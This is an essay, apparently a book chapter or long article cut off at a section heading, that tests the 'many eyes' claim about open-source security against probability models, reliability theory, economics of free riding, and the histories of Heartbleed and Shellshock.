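# Long-Hidden Vulnerabilities in Heavily Reviewed Code and the Many-Eyes Claim

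## What the many-eyes claim says

The many-eyes claim, also known as Linus's law, holds that when enough people use and read a piece of software, they find and fix its bugs quickly. It comes from Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), which describes how volunteers built Linux, the core of a free operating system. Raymond named the law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Linux is open source, which means anyone may read and propose changes to its source code, the text that programmers write and computers run.

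The claim has since become a common reason for trusting software, but several of the most widely used open programs carried serious security flaws for years. The best known is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that came to light in 2014. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) restates the argument in a discussion of transparent AI.

### Raymond's statement

Raymond offered "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" as the informal version of a longer claim. Both versions appear in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of the essay. In the longer one, he predicts that if a project has enough beta-testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly" and its solution will be "obvious to someone". Beta-testers run early versions of a program and report what goes wrong, while co-developers also read the code and change it. The slogan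 leaves out the testers and the words "almost" and "quickly".

Raymond first wrote that every problem "will be transparent to somebody". Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands and fixes it, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge". Raymond called the correction important but still held that both steps tend to happen fast.

Raymond expected many people to find bugs quickly because they differ from one another. Each new user strains the program in a slightly different way, and each new developer brings different habits and tools, so a bug that baffles one person may be easy for another. The work also divides well, since debuggers need to talk to a coordinator but hardly to one another. Raymond (2002) explained the mechanism further in a chapter he wrote three years after the original essay. A single fault can produce several symptoms,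 and there are several ways to trace the symptoms back to the fault, some much harder than others. Nobody can tell from a symptom which way is easy, so a lone expert may well start with a hard one, while a large group working at the same time will probably include someone who tries the easy one.

Every trail in that account starts from a symptom. Something has gone wrong on somebody's machine, and people go looking for the cause.

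Raymond pointed to Linux itself as evidence. He argued that if the law were false, a system so complex, worked on by so many people, should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered "deep" bugs. Instead, Linux machines ran for months or years without stopping. This is decent evidence about bugs that stop machines, but not about flaws that let intruders in, since those don't affect uptime.

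### Four claims under one name

People who invoke Linus's law may have any of four claims in mind, and the four need very different evidence.

The mildest version of the claim is that somebody finds every bug eventually. Almost no observation could refute this, because a bug that has survived for twenty years may still be found next week. It also gives people running the software little reassurance in the meantime. Raymond made the stronger claim that people find bugs quickly, which researchers can check if they can date both the change that introduced a flaw and the change that removed it.

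The famous passage does not quite say that open code is safer than closed code, whose owner keeps the source secret. Raymond's "cathedral" and "bazaar" are styles of work, and both can be open source. In the cathedral, a small group works for months between releases. His example is the core of Emacs, a text editor whose source was public. The bazaar releases constantly and lets everyone join in. Raymond did compare open and closed code outside the essay. Webster (1999), *Eric Raymond*, excerpted an interview in which he said that "you just can't trust closed source" where security and reliability matter. Raymond (2000), *Designed for Insecurity — reprised*, repeated that users cannot trust closed code because they cannot see what it does.

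In *Open Source and Security*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) made the comparison more carefully. He argued that the only way to tell good security code from bad is for experts to examine it repeatedly over years, and that publishing the code is the cheapest way to get them to do it. He added that this works only if experts choose to look at the code and maintainers promptly fix what the experts find. On the first condition, he said he could name a dozen open security libraries that nobody had ever evaluated.

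The most ambitious form of the claim is that if many people have examined a program for a long time and nobody is reporting flaws, few remain. Raymond never wrote this about security, but he reasoned similarly from the fact that Linux had not collapsed. Schneier came close to it when he judged that two-year-old open code probably has far fewer security flaws than proprietary code, because people will have found and fixed so many. *Review by many eyes does not always prevent buggy code* (2017) calls the belief that review irons out every bug a dangerous myth. Yet people rely on a similar belief when they trust a program because it is already widely used.

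A lack of reported flaws is evidence that code is secure only if people have looked for flaws, were able to recognise them, and reported what they found. The number of flaws must also fall as they work, which is not a safe assumption either. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) accepts that mature programs improve, but points out that new code keeps adding flaws. It also cites Rescorla's study of two web servers, Apache and Microsoft's IIS, from which he concluded that finding and fixing vulnerabilities may not make software substantially more secure.

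### Why a vulnerability differs from an ordinary bug

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner did not intend. Suppose a cinema sells tickets on its website, charging ten pounds times whatever number the customer types in the quantity box. The programmer has made two mistakes. The site puts the wrong date on tickets for shows after midnight, and it accepts quantities below one.

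Customers discover the wrong date on the first weekend, when they turn up on the wrong night and complain, and the programmer fixes it by Monday. Nobody notices the missing line, because people type 1, 2 or 4 and the program charges them correctly. Then a thief types −30, and the program pays three hundred pounds to his card. A million honest customers had used that box before him, but none had typed a negative number.

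The negative number is the trigger, the input or condition that exposes a flaw. Until somebody supplies it and notices the result, the flaw is latent, meaning it is present in the released system but unrecognised.

In *Open Source and Security*, a 2005 book chapter, Ben Laurie drew on his experience of reviewing OpenSSL to distinguish reliability from security. He wrote that software is reliable if it does what people expect when they operate it as expected, and secure if it does what they expect under all circumstances. Ordinary users test reliability through normal use, but testing security requires someone to imagine a hostile user. *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects* (2024) gives this requirement as one reason security bugs can be harder to deal with than functional ones.

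Torvalds has taken the other side, saying that "security problems are just bugs". *The most frequent programming mistakes that cause software vulnerabilities* (Barbosa, Cerveira and colleagues, 2019) quotes this remark, and its data give it some support. The study classified 147 published vulnerabilities in Linux, OpenSSH (a program for remote login) and Xen (which runs several operating systems on one machine). Simple mistakes, such as a missing "if", were by far the most frequent, and the cinema's missing line is a mistake of this kind.

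I take these positions to be compatible—

the programmer makes the same kind of slip in both cases, and the difference lies in whether anything then happens to an honest user that would send somebody looking. Schneier overstated the difference when he wrote that "no amount of beta testing can ever uncover a security flaw". Customers' fingers slip, and sooner or later one of them types a minus sign. Laurie observed that vulnerabilities usually come to light in much this way, when software misbehaves on unusual input and somebody investigates.

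### What counts as looking

"Eyeballs" covers several activities, and they would fare very differently against the cinema's missing line.

Ordinary use would reveal a long-hidden vulnerability only by luck. *Shallow bugs versus reported bugs* distinguishes two groups that the slogan combines. With enough readers, somebody fixes the bug, and with enough users, somebody reports it. Many programs have one group but not the other.

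In patch review, a colleague reads a proposed change (a patch) before it is added to the program. The reviewer could well spot the missing line, but most review is about other things. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) examined two large open-source projects, OpenStack (software for running cloud services) and Qt (a toolkit for building applications), and found that security defects came up in less than 1% of the review discussion. Reviewers could have overlooked them, or there could have been few to find, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

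An audit is a deliberate search of existing code for security flaws. Laurie audited OpenSSL with funding from the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He had put it off until he got the funding because the job was big and he was sure he would find something. He found exploitable flaws and doubted he would ever finish.

Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of altered or random inputs and watches for crashes. Laurie described a crude form in which testers send a program the same character thousands of times. When somebody did this to Apache with the letter A, though eight letters would have been enough, the server read them as a hexadecimal number, in which A is a digit, and the number came out negative. A fuzzer would soon enter a negative number in the cinema's quantity box too, but the program wouldn't crash, so the test would pass unless its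 operators had set it to treat a payout as a failure.

*Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) describes bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws to the developer, as increasingly popular with companies. Bounties attract people who deliberately try unexpected inputs, such as −30, to find flaws.

A reported vulnerability may receive a number and a description in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *Detecting Security Fixes in Open-Source Repositories using Static Code Analyzers* (2021) calls CVE the standard for identifying vulnerabilities, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database builds on it. Most studies count CVEs. This count measures discovery, so a program with no entries may be sound or may have escaped attention. A vulnerability's lifetime runs from the change that introduced it to the change that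 fixed it.

### Early objections

One case that is awkward for the law predates it. Kerberos, a system from MIT that lets computers on a network verify who is who, had always come with its source code, and Simson Garfinkel (1999) reported in *Wide Open* that thousands of programmers had examined that code. In February 1996, fifteen months before Raymond first presented his essay, researchers at Purdue University found that they could forge Kerberos keys in seconds because of a fault in version 4's random number generator that had been there for more than a decade. Predictable keys work normally for honest users, so the fault caused no symptoms for them to report.

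In *Standing in Front of the Open Source Steamroller*, a chapter from about 2005, software engineer and columnist Robert Glass objected that the many-eyes claim lacked evidence. He wrote that it assumes people thoroughly review all open code, whereas volunteers read what interests them and skip the rest. Nobody had data on how much code anyone reviewed. He added that only programmers can read code, while the largest category of software, business applications such as payroll, serves non-programmers. He did not conclude that open source was worse, and he found very little evidence for either side on security.

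Glass took the slogan to be about reading code, but Raymond's longer version also includes testers, so part of Glass's objection does not apply. Still, Raymond's own later chapter says that users who do not know the source tend to send in reports of little use, which means the claim depends heavily on readers after all. Glass went too far in calling the belief "unprovable", because projects keep records of their reviews and researchers can count them. Later critics have been blunter than Glass, and some have replied that nobody was really looking.

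A 2006 post on Microsoft's security blog challenged the hidden assumptions in the many-eyes claim. It quoted a paper commissioned by Red Hat, a Linux company, which said that software "will be more secure when you can inspect the code". The post replied that being able to inspect code does not mean that anyone inspects it. It also noted that Raymond's longer version of the claim mentions neither visual inspection nor open source. It argued that any company with enough testers and developers could claim the same benefit, and said that Microsoft had tested one Windows update on more than a million beta users.

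Although Microsoft was selling the main rival to Linux, this reading of Raymond is accurate. The million beta users have the same weakness as the cinema's customers. They are very good at finding bugs that cause crashes in daily use, but most of them will never send a hostile input.

In *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs*, Daniel Stenberg (2015), who leads the widely used open-source data transfer tool curl, reviewed all 30 vulnerabilities the project had logged in 16 years. On average, each had been in the code for 2,100 days (more than five and a half years, or about 30 releases) when the developers fixed it. None was especially intricate, and Stenberg judged them all "pretty obvious once you spot them".

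The project published its findings on a flaw an average of 19 days after somebody reported it. Nearly all of the 2,100 days therefore passed before anyone found the flaw. This fits Torvalds's remark about the bigger challenge and Laurie's view that many eyes speed up the fixing of known flaws but do little to reveal unknown ones. Thirty flaws in one project is a small sample, and the average leaves out flaws nobody had yet found. Stenberg's impression from the reports was that people had seldom found the flaws by reading the code, and had typically come upon them while looking for the cause of some problem. His version of the law was "eventually, bugs are found", with the stress on "eventually".

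## What probability predicts when more people look

Stenberg's "eventually" doesn't specify how much sooner a flaw should be found when more people look for it. Elementary probability gives an answer for a simple case, in which a program contains a single flaw and each reviewer has a chance p of finding it. Each reviewer misses it with probability 1 − p. If the misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance that the next will miss it too, then n reviewers all miss the flaw with probability (1 − p)^n.

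If p is 0.01, each reviewer has a one in a hundred chance of finding the flaw. A hundred reviewers will all miss it about 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. With 460 reviewers, the figure drops to about 1%. Every 69 extra reviewers halve it. This is the many-eyes claim at its strongest, because a large enough crowd almost always finds the flaw even though each reviewer is unlikely to.

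The formula holds when attempts are independent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to AI language models that repeatedly try the same problem. On each of 128 mathematics problems, the chance that every attempt had failed fell roughly exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. But a model's attempts are separate random draws, and human reviewers are not independent in this way because they read the same books and talk to one another.

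The number of reviewers needed also depends heavily on p. If p is 0.001, reducing the chance of a miss to 1% takes about 4,600 reviewers. If p is zero, as it is for cinema customers who never type a negative number, adding more people doesn't reduce the chance of a miss at all.

### Reviewers who miss the same things

Raymond's case for the crowd rested on its members differing from one another. Suppose instead that there is a chance c that they all share a gap that hides this particular flaw. Perhaps they learned from the same textbook, or they all assume that some other part of the program has already checked the input. If they share the gap, nobody finds the flaw, and if they don't, the earlier formula applies. The chance that everybody misses it becomes:

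c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n

This never falls below c, however many reviewers join. The table compares independent reviewers with reviewers who have a 20% chance of sharing a gap, with p held at 0.01.

| Reviewers | Chance all miss, independent | Chance all miss, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.2% |
| 100 | 37% | 49% |
| 460 | 1% | 21% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 20% |

After the first few hundred reviewers, the kind of reviewer added matters much more than the number. Adding another hundred of the same kind to the 460 leaves the chance of a miss just above 20%, while adding a hundred who are no more skilled but do not share the gap lowers it to about 8%.

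Engineers met this problem when they tried to make systems very reliable by having separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would not all fail together. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli called the assumption of independent failures problematic and argued that no experiment could justify it at the reliability life-critical systems need. They were writing about programmers, but reviewers can also make mistakes on the same difficult passages.

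### Many flaws, some much harder than others

A large program has many flaws, and testers find the easy ones first. The chance that any one flaw survives falls exponentially with testing, but when Edward Adams studied the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems in the 1980s, he found that their failure rate fell only in proportion to 1/t after t hours of testing. This much slower improvement puzzled reliability engineers, and Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) set out to explain it in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*.

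If a flaw causes a failure ε times per hour of testing, on average, the chance that it is still there after t hours is e^(−εt), where e is about 2.718. It can cause a failure in the next hour only if it is still there, so on average it adds ε × e^(−εt) to the program's failure rate. That amount is greatest when ε equals 1/t. Flaws that cause failures more often than this are probably gone already, and rarer ones are probably still there but seldom cause failures. So after 1,000 hours, the flaws that add most to the failure rate are those that cause a failure about once in 1,000 hours.

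A single flaw adds at most 1/(et) to the failure rate. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) uses this to show that N flaws together add at most N/(et), whatever their individual rates. The proof assumes that the pattern of use stays the same, that somebody fixes each flaw the first time it causes a failure, and that the fix does not affect the other flaws.

This is only an upper limit. Brady and colleagues argued that the failure rate in a large system will actually be close to k/t, where k is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code. They started from the fact that flaws disappear as fast as tests expose them, and showed that the failure rate multiplied by t can never exceed a fixed amount. They then argued that this product stays near that amount over a wide range of t when the flaws vary widely in how often they cause failures,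 with about as many that cause a failure once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours as once in 10,000 to 100,000. By the time testers have cleared the flaws in one band, those in the next are causing most of the failures.

The next table sets the fate of one flaw beside that of a large system with k = 10.

| Hours of testing | Chance that a once-in-1,000-hours flaw remains | Average hours to the system's next failure | Flaws removed since the row above |
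|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | |
| 1,000 | 37% | 100 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 1,000 | 23 |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 10,000 | 23 |

The single flaw is almost certainly gone by the third row. The system keeps improving, but each row takes ten times as much testing as the one before to remove another 23 flaws.

The 1/t rule depends on a program having some very hard flaws. Without them, the failure rate would eventually fall much faster. The mathematics allows k to be negligible, but Brady and colleagues inferred that it is not, because large systems are known to be hard to debug. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar condition in AI models: the share of problems still unsolved after many attempts falls slowly only if enough of the problems have a tiny chance of success on each try. When they studied attempts to make models break their safety rules, every prompt succeeded against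 one small model, Llama 3 8B, within the permitted number of tries, and the slow decline did not appear. They counted unsolved problems rather than failures per hour, but in both cases the outcome depends on how many very hard items there are.

The limit and the 1/t rule both hold for a program used the way its testers used it. Brady and colleagues observed that when testers hand "tested" software to somebody else, the new person often finds important bugs quite quickly. Bishop calculated the effect of a change in use for a toy program with two branches of equal length. Testers send 99% of their inputs down one branch, and users later divide their inputs evenly between the two. If flaws are equally likely in every line, the upper limit on the failure rate rises about 17-fold. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who always chose the neglected branch, as the cinema's thief did, would raise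 the original limit about 34-fold.

### A lone attacker against ten million hours of testing

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist and co-author of the 1/t result, used similar reasoning in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) to argue that even a huge team of defenders can lose to one determined person. He supposed that a product such as Windows 2000 contains a million bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours of testing. His hypothetical attacker, Paddy, works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the army's systems, has the full source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

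Together, the million bugs cause a failure every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one a year. Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 in the same year, with a 10% chance that Paddy's bug was among them. Both figures are ten times too high, since ten million hours of testing would yield about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance. The correction strengthens Anderson's argument. Paddy can use any bug, but Brian has to find the one Paddy found, and even with ten thousand times as many hours of testing each year, he would need about 69 years for an even chance of finding it.

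Paddy's advantage in Anderson's example depends more on the number of flaws than on their being equally hard to find. If some were easier, Brian would clear those first and leave Paddy only the hard ones. But under Bishop's limit, a million flaws of mixed difficulty could still cause a failure as often as every 27 hours after Brian's ten million hours of testing, so the limit doesn't rule out Paddy finding one. If the program had only 1,000 flaws, the limit would be one failure in about 27,000 hours, and Paddy's year of work would have less than a 4% chance of success, provided he tested in the same way as Brian.

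Anderson considered several ways Brian's disadvantage might shrink. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs a hundred volunteers or some friends to trade discoveries with, but that is still far less effort than Brian's. A single change might remove a whole class of flaws, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) blocks a common type of memory error. Or designers could make the security-critical part small enough for testers to find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this soon, because it would make work harder for the developers they want to attract.

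Eric Rescorla, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004), restated the point as the difference between finding one bug and finding all of them. According to Anderson, the same reasoning leads to Rescorla's doubts about the value of fixing flaws. If different people find different flaws, publishing and fixing one barely slows attackers on updated machines but gives them an easy way into machines that nobody has updated. The argument weakens if attackers tend to find the same flaws as defenders, because each fix then removes a flaw that an attacker would probably have used.

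### Whether open code changes the balance

Brian could read the source code, and Paddy presumably could not. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson asked what would happen if everybody could read it. He concluded that, under ideal conditions, opening the code helps attackers and defenders equally.

Suppose that hiding the source makes every flaw five times as hard to find, for testers as well as attackers. Then 10,000 hours of testing removes only as many flaws as 2,000 hours would have with the code open. Under the 1/t rule, the released program would fail five times as often for somebody who had the source. Attackers don't have it, so they find flaws at a fifth of that rate, which is the same rate as in open code.

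A company could try to get around this result by giving the source only to its own testers. Anderson replied that a few dozen insiders might work on a commercial product for a year before tens of thousands of outside beta-testers take over. Even if having the source made the insiders a hundred times as effective, the outsiders' much greater effort would soon far outweigh theirs.

Anderson's later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, spelled out the conditions. There must be enough flaws for statistics to work, and they must be independent and identically distributed. People must discover them at random and fix them immediately. Anderson compared the result to an economics theorem that well-behaved auctions all raise the same revenue on average. Real auctions don't, and the theorem is useful because it draws attention to the reasons.

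The argument does not contradict the basic many-eyes claim, because more testing still makes a program more reliable in this model. It rejects only the presumption that open code must be safer than closed code simply because more people can read it.

Several things could give open code an advantage. Programmers may take more care when they know strangers will read their work, which would lower k. Users of an open project may be more willing to report faults, and its maintainers more willing to listen. Anderson had found that some sellers of closed security products kept quiet about flaws until something like television publicity forced them to act. One company spent the entire grace period before publication arguing over which department was to blame.

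Other conditions favour the attacker. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search open code for places where it might work, whereas testing it on a closed program takes more effort. Source code also makes it easier to spot recent additions, where most bugs are. Attackers can concentrate on a dull component that volunteers have ignored, and Anderson doubted that the volunteers looking at Linux's smartcard drivers could match what an enemy government might spend on those drivers. *Economics*, a chapter in the third edition of Anderson's textbook, cites Sam Ransbotham's 2010 finding that attackers turned bugs into working attacks faster in open-source software.

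Slow repairs upset the balance for any kind of code. Adams found that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time somebody reported them. Similar flaws also upset it, though not always in the same direction. A common type of memory error was an easy target for attackers at first, but defenders then built tools against the whole class. Banks fared worse with the processors that protect cash-machine PINs, which hardly anyone outside the payment industry had looked at in about twenty years of use. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

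Anderson also tried to judge the real balance from vulnerability reports. Windows and Linux were each getting about fifty a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. He reasoned that the extra users should have made Windows 10 to 20 times as reliable, so Linux must have caught up through better code or better testing. This doesn't follow from his own formula. If a program has twenty times as many testers, each hour of testing is a twentieth as likely to expose a new flaw, but there are twenty times as many hours of testing in a year. After the early surge of reports, two programs of the same age and original quality would therefore get the same number of reports each year, however many testers each had. The advantage of having more testers is the additional flaws they have already cleared.

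### Leaving the looking to others

So far, we have assumed that every added person actually looks at the code. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian examined why they might not. He treated reliability as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. Each person weighs the cost of their own effort against their own benefit from a working system. When reliability depends on everybody's total effort, the person with the most to gain relative to their cost does all the work, and the rest free ride.

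Suppose fifty companies use the same open program, which has one serious flaw. Each hour of searching costs £100 and has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and each company will lose £20,000 if nobody finds it. All the companies must set their budgets in advance. For a company acting alone, the first hour is worth 1% of £20,000, or £200. Later hours are worth less, because an earlier one may already have found the flaw. After 69 hours, there is an even chance the flaw is still hidden, so another hour is worth only the £100 it costs, and the company stops.

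The other 49 companies don't change this calculation. Once any company has paid for 69 hours, none of the others has a reason to pay for more. But an hour that protects all fifty is worth fifty times as much to the group as to one company, so together they would do best to buy about 460 hours, which would cut the chance of a miss to 1%. This is an example of Varian's general result that, for identical people, the ideal amount of effort rises as the group grows while the actual amount stays the same. If the companies act in turn and can see what the others have done, the outcome may be even worse, because the first can do nothing and leave the job to one that cares less.

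The model gives more support to the many-eyes claim when it accounts for differences between people, because a larger crowd is more likely to include someone who can do the work at low cost or enjoys it. If one of the fifty companies had an engineer who liked hunting for bugs so much that an hour cost the company only £10, it would pay for about 300 hours by itself and leave only a 5% chance of a miss. The crowd helps in this case because it happens to include that engineer, so the program's safety depends on the engineer staying interested.

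Adding people can also do harm. Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished goods that depend on the sum of everyone's contributions from goods that depend on the smallest contribution, as a chain depends on its weakest link. *Economics* applies this distinction to software, where testing depends largely on total effort but one careless programmer can put a vulnerability into everyone's copy. Attracting more contributors to an open project therefore increases the number of people who might introduce a flaw as well as the number who might find one.

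Varian showed that a fine can restore the ideal level of effort in the total-effort case if it falls on whoever can prevent failure at the lowest cost and equals the losses that a failure would cause everyone else. Paying somebody to look is simpler, and it is what got Laurie to start his audit of OpenSSL. The people in Varian's model care only about their own costs and losses, so pride, reputation and curiosity matter only if they reduce the perceived cost of the work. Those motives are strong among open-source programmers, so the model may well underestimate how much they would do.

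### What the formulas cannot supply

This reasoning does not give the real values of p and c. The 1% and 20% used above are illustrations, and modest changes to them would make an excellent crowd of reviewers useless.

Testing reviewers one at a time cannot show whether they share a gap. If p is 0.01 and c is 0.2, a lone reviewer finds the flaw 0.8% of the time. A reviewer with no shared gap and a p of 0.008 would find it equally often. But in groups of 460, the independent reviewers all miss the flaw about 2.5% of the time, against 21% for those with the shared gap. To tell the two kinds apart, an experimenter has to give many people the same flaws and see whether they miss the same ones. Even then, the detection rates apply to the flaws and reviewers in the experiment, and p may be very different for a flaw that has already survived years of review.

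The ages of known vulnerabilities follow a roughly exponential curve, but p can't be calculated from them either. A flaw that lasted ten years could have had thousands of readers who each had almost no chance of noticing it, or hardly any readers.

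## Heartbleed, Shellshock, Log4Shell and how each went unseen

Heartbleed, Shellshock and Log4Shell are the usual examples in arguments about the many-eyes claim. They went unnoticed in very widely used free and open-source software for about two, twenty-five and eight years respectively, for quite different reasons. Enough is on record about each to tell whether the code lacked readers or had readers who could not see the problem.

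### A missing check in OpenSSL

OpenSSL is a library, or set of ready-made routines, that a large share of websites use to encrypt their traffic. At the end of 2011, its developers added a minor feature called the heartbeat, which lets either computer on an idle connection check that the other is still there.

One computer sends a short piece of text and a number stating how long the text is. The other stores the message in memory and sends back the stated number of characters, starting where the text begins. If the text is "tulip" and the number is 5, the reply is "tulip". But OpenSSL never compared the number with the real length of the text. If somebody sent "tulip" and claimed it was 60,000 characters long, the reply contained "tulip" followed by the next 59,995 characters in memory. Those could include other people's passwords or the secret key the website uses to prove its identity.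 One request could fetch about 64 kilobytes, and an attacker could keep sending requests.

In its advisory of 7 April 2014, OpenSSL (2014) called this "a missing bounds check". The mistake is the same as the cinema's, since both programs accept a number from a stranger without checking it. The fix took a few lines, which make the program ignore any request whose stated length is greater than the message's actual length.

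Robin Seggelmann, then a doctoral student in Germany, wrote the heartbeat code. He had submitted many other fixes and features to OpenSSL. The Daily Dot quotes him as saying that in this one he "missed validating a variable containing a length". Stephen Henson, one of the project's four core developers, reviewed the change, and The Register (2014) quotes Seggelmann as saying that the reviewer missed the error too. Henson added the code on New Year's Eve 2011, and OpenSSL released it in March 2012 with the heartbeat switched on by default.

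Nobody reported the flaw for the next two years. Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, wrote that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL and none of them reviewed the code after its release. That may be too strong. Carvalho, DeMott and colleagues (2014), in *Heartbleed 101*, pointed out that people rarely report a search that finds nothing, so nobody can know who had examined OpenSSL or with what tools. The code was unglamorous, and *attack of the week openssl heartbleed* (2014) contrasted the flaw, which involved no interesting cryptography, with the clever attacks on encryption of the preceding years. Only one person worked full-time on OpenSSL at the time.

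### Why the usual tools missed Heartbleed

Programmers also had software that searches source code for exactly this kind of error. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, reviewed the leading commercial tools and concluded that none of them, as normally configured, would have found the flaw, for similar reasons. OpenSSL reached the message through several layers of indirect references and reused old blocks of memory, so a tool could not easily determine where the message ended. The steps that decrypt a message also looked enough like safety checks that a tool could treat the contents as already checked.

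Carvalho and colleagues suggested running several tools, since one may catch what another misses. This would have helped little with Heartbleed because the commercial tools had the same gap, as reviewers with the same training can. CQual++, a less common research tool, did find the flaw when someone at a government laboratory tried it afterwards. The maker of another tool found the flaw by turning on a slower form of analysis for the right part of the code, but Wheeler did not count this because someone who already knows where a flaw is doesn't need a tool to find it.

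Ordinary testing was also unlikely to find the bug in OpenSSL. Most developers test whether a program gives the right answer to correct input, because users complain about wrong answers. Another common test checks whether two independently written programs can communicate, but programs that work properly send each other messages with correct lengths. Measuring how much of the code the tests run wouldn't have helped, because it only reveals untested lines, and the bug was a missing check on a message's length.

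Wheeler discussed this with Raymond, who argued that thorough enough conventional testing produces software that almost never breaks. Wheeler agreed about ordinary bugs but thought testing with correct input was practically useless for security.

A fuzzer, which sends a program bad input, could easily have sent a false length. But the server would have replied and kept running, and most fuzzers rely on crashes to detect flaws. Carvalho and colleagues explained that testers can place each block of memory next to a forbidden area, so that reading even one character past the end of the block stops the program. They concluded that nobody had fuzzed the heartbeat this way, because doing so would have exposed the flaw.

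### Two discoveries in twelve days

Neel Mehta of Google found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014. ForAllSecure's *The Fuzzing Files* quotes him as saying he was "doing laborious auditing of OpenSSL", line by line. He had started mainly because serious flaws had turned up in the previous weeks in other encryption software, from Apple and the GnuTLS project. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish company that sold testing tools, found Heartbleed on 2 April. Their research chief told eWEEK that they had been improving SafeGuard, a feature of the company's fuzzer.

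Google had already told a few other companies by then, so Codenomicon might have heard a rumour. But Eronen (2014), writing from Finland's national cyber security centre, said in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* that the company had found the flaw independently. The centre had handled Codenomicon's report.

Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years and was then found twice within twelve days, which suggests that the way people looked for bugs had changed. Neither discovery needed more reviewers. Mehta was reading old code to find a vulnerability, whereas Henson had been reviewing a new feature that worked. Codenomicon had a tool that could detect more than crashes.

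The security researcher Kaminsky (2014) complained that noticing an unchecked length should not take heroism and one of the field's cleverest people when the patch plainly contains a length field. The flaw is indeed easy to see once somebody points to it. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, a study of the damage, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues likewise thought that a code review would probably have uncovered it. But one code review had already missed it, so their claim is convincing only for the kind of audit that Mehta did.

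Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections were vulnerable to Heartbleed, including at least 44 of the 100 most visited. Their scanner had a bug that recorded a website as safe when a test timed out, so they had to allow for wrong results on roughly 6.5% to 10.5% of machines.

"The Matter of Heartbleed" reports that a search of stored network traffic found no attacks from before the bug was announced. The recordings covered only a few networks and certain months, so widespread scanning was unlikely in those periods, but a careful attack on a few targets remains possible. The first recorded attempt came less than 22 hours after the announcement. Attackers later used Heartbleed to break into Community Health Systems, an American hospital company, and stole data on an estimated 4.5 million patients.

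According to Linux Today's *Heartbleed coder admits oversight but backs open source*, Seggelmann told the *Guardian* that the eventual discovery showed the value of publicly available code. Mehta's discovery supports this view, since an outsider could not have audited OpenSSL line by line without the source. But Codenomicon's fuzzer sent unexpected messages to a running program, which testers can also do with closed software.

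### A feature from 1989 meets the web

Bash is a shell, a program that carries out typed commands, and it comes with most Linux systems. When one program starts another, it can pass along environment variables, which are named values such as the user's language. In 1989 Brian Fox, who wrote Bash, added a feature that stored the definitions of users' own commands in environment variables, so that the next copy of Bash could use those commands too.

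Each time Bash started, it searched its environment variables for values that began with a particular four-character sequence and treated those as function definitions. Chazelas (2014), in *Shellshock timeline*, explained that the code just replaced an equals sign with a space and interpreted the result as a command. Bash also ran anything that followed the definition, so if somebody added an instruction to delete a file, Bash deleted the file as soon as it started.

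This was fairly harmless in 1989, because anyone who could set environment variables could normally run commands anyway. That changed in the 1990s, when many web servers adopted CGI, a standard way of passing a visitor's request to another program. CGI puts details of the request into environment variables, including the name of the visitor's browser, which the browser itself supplies. An attacker could send a function definition followed by a command in place of that name. If the web server then started Bash, Bash ran the command. Shellshock could therefore let strangers take over a server, not just read parts of its memory as Heartbleed did.

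Nobody had changed the faulty lines in the meantime. Chazelas first dated the feature to a later version, then corrected himself 16 minutes later using Bash's change log, which shows that Fox added it on 5 August 1989 and released it on 1 September. Fox did not hide the feature, and Kobrin's *Shellshock timeline* cites a public message advertising it a week after the release.

A careful reviewer in 1989 could reasonably have approved this code. The formulas for the chance of missing a flaw assume that the flaw is already there, but this code became dangerous only after it was written. A review can go out of date even when the code has not changed, and nothing obvious prompted Bash's users to repeat it. CGI's designers might have asked what a shell does with environment variables, but they would not have found the answer in the manual. It mentioned that Bash could pass on definitions, but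 it did not explain how or mention that Bash examined every variable.

*Shellshock* (Wheeler, 2014) quotes Michal Zalewski, a Google security researcher, as saying that before the discovery it would not have occurred to most people that auditing Bash was a good use of their time. They thought of encryption software as security software, and of a shell as a tool for people who were already logged in.

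### How Chazelas found it

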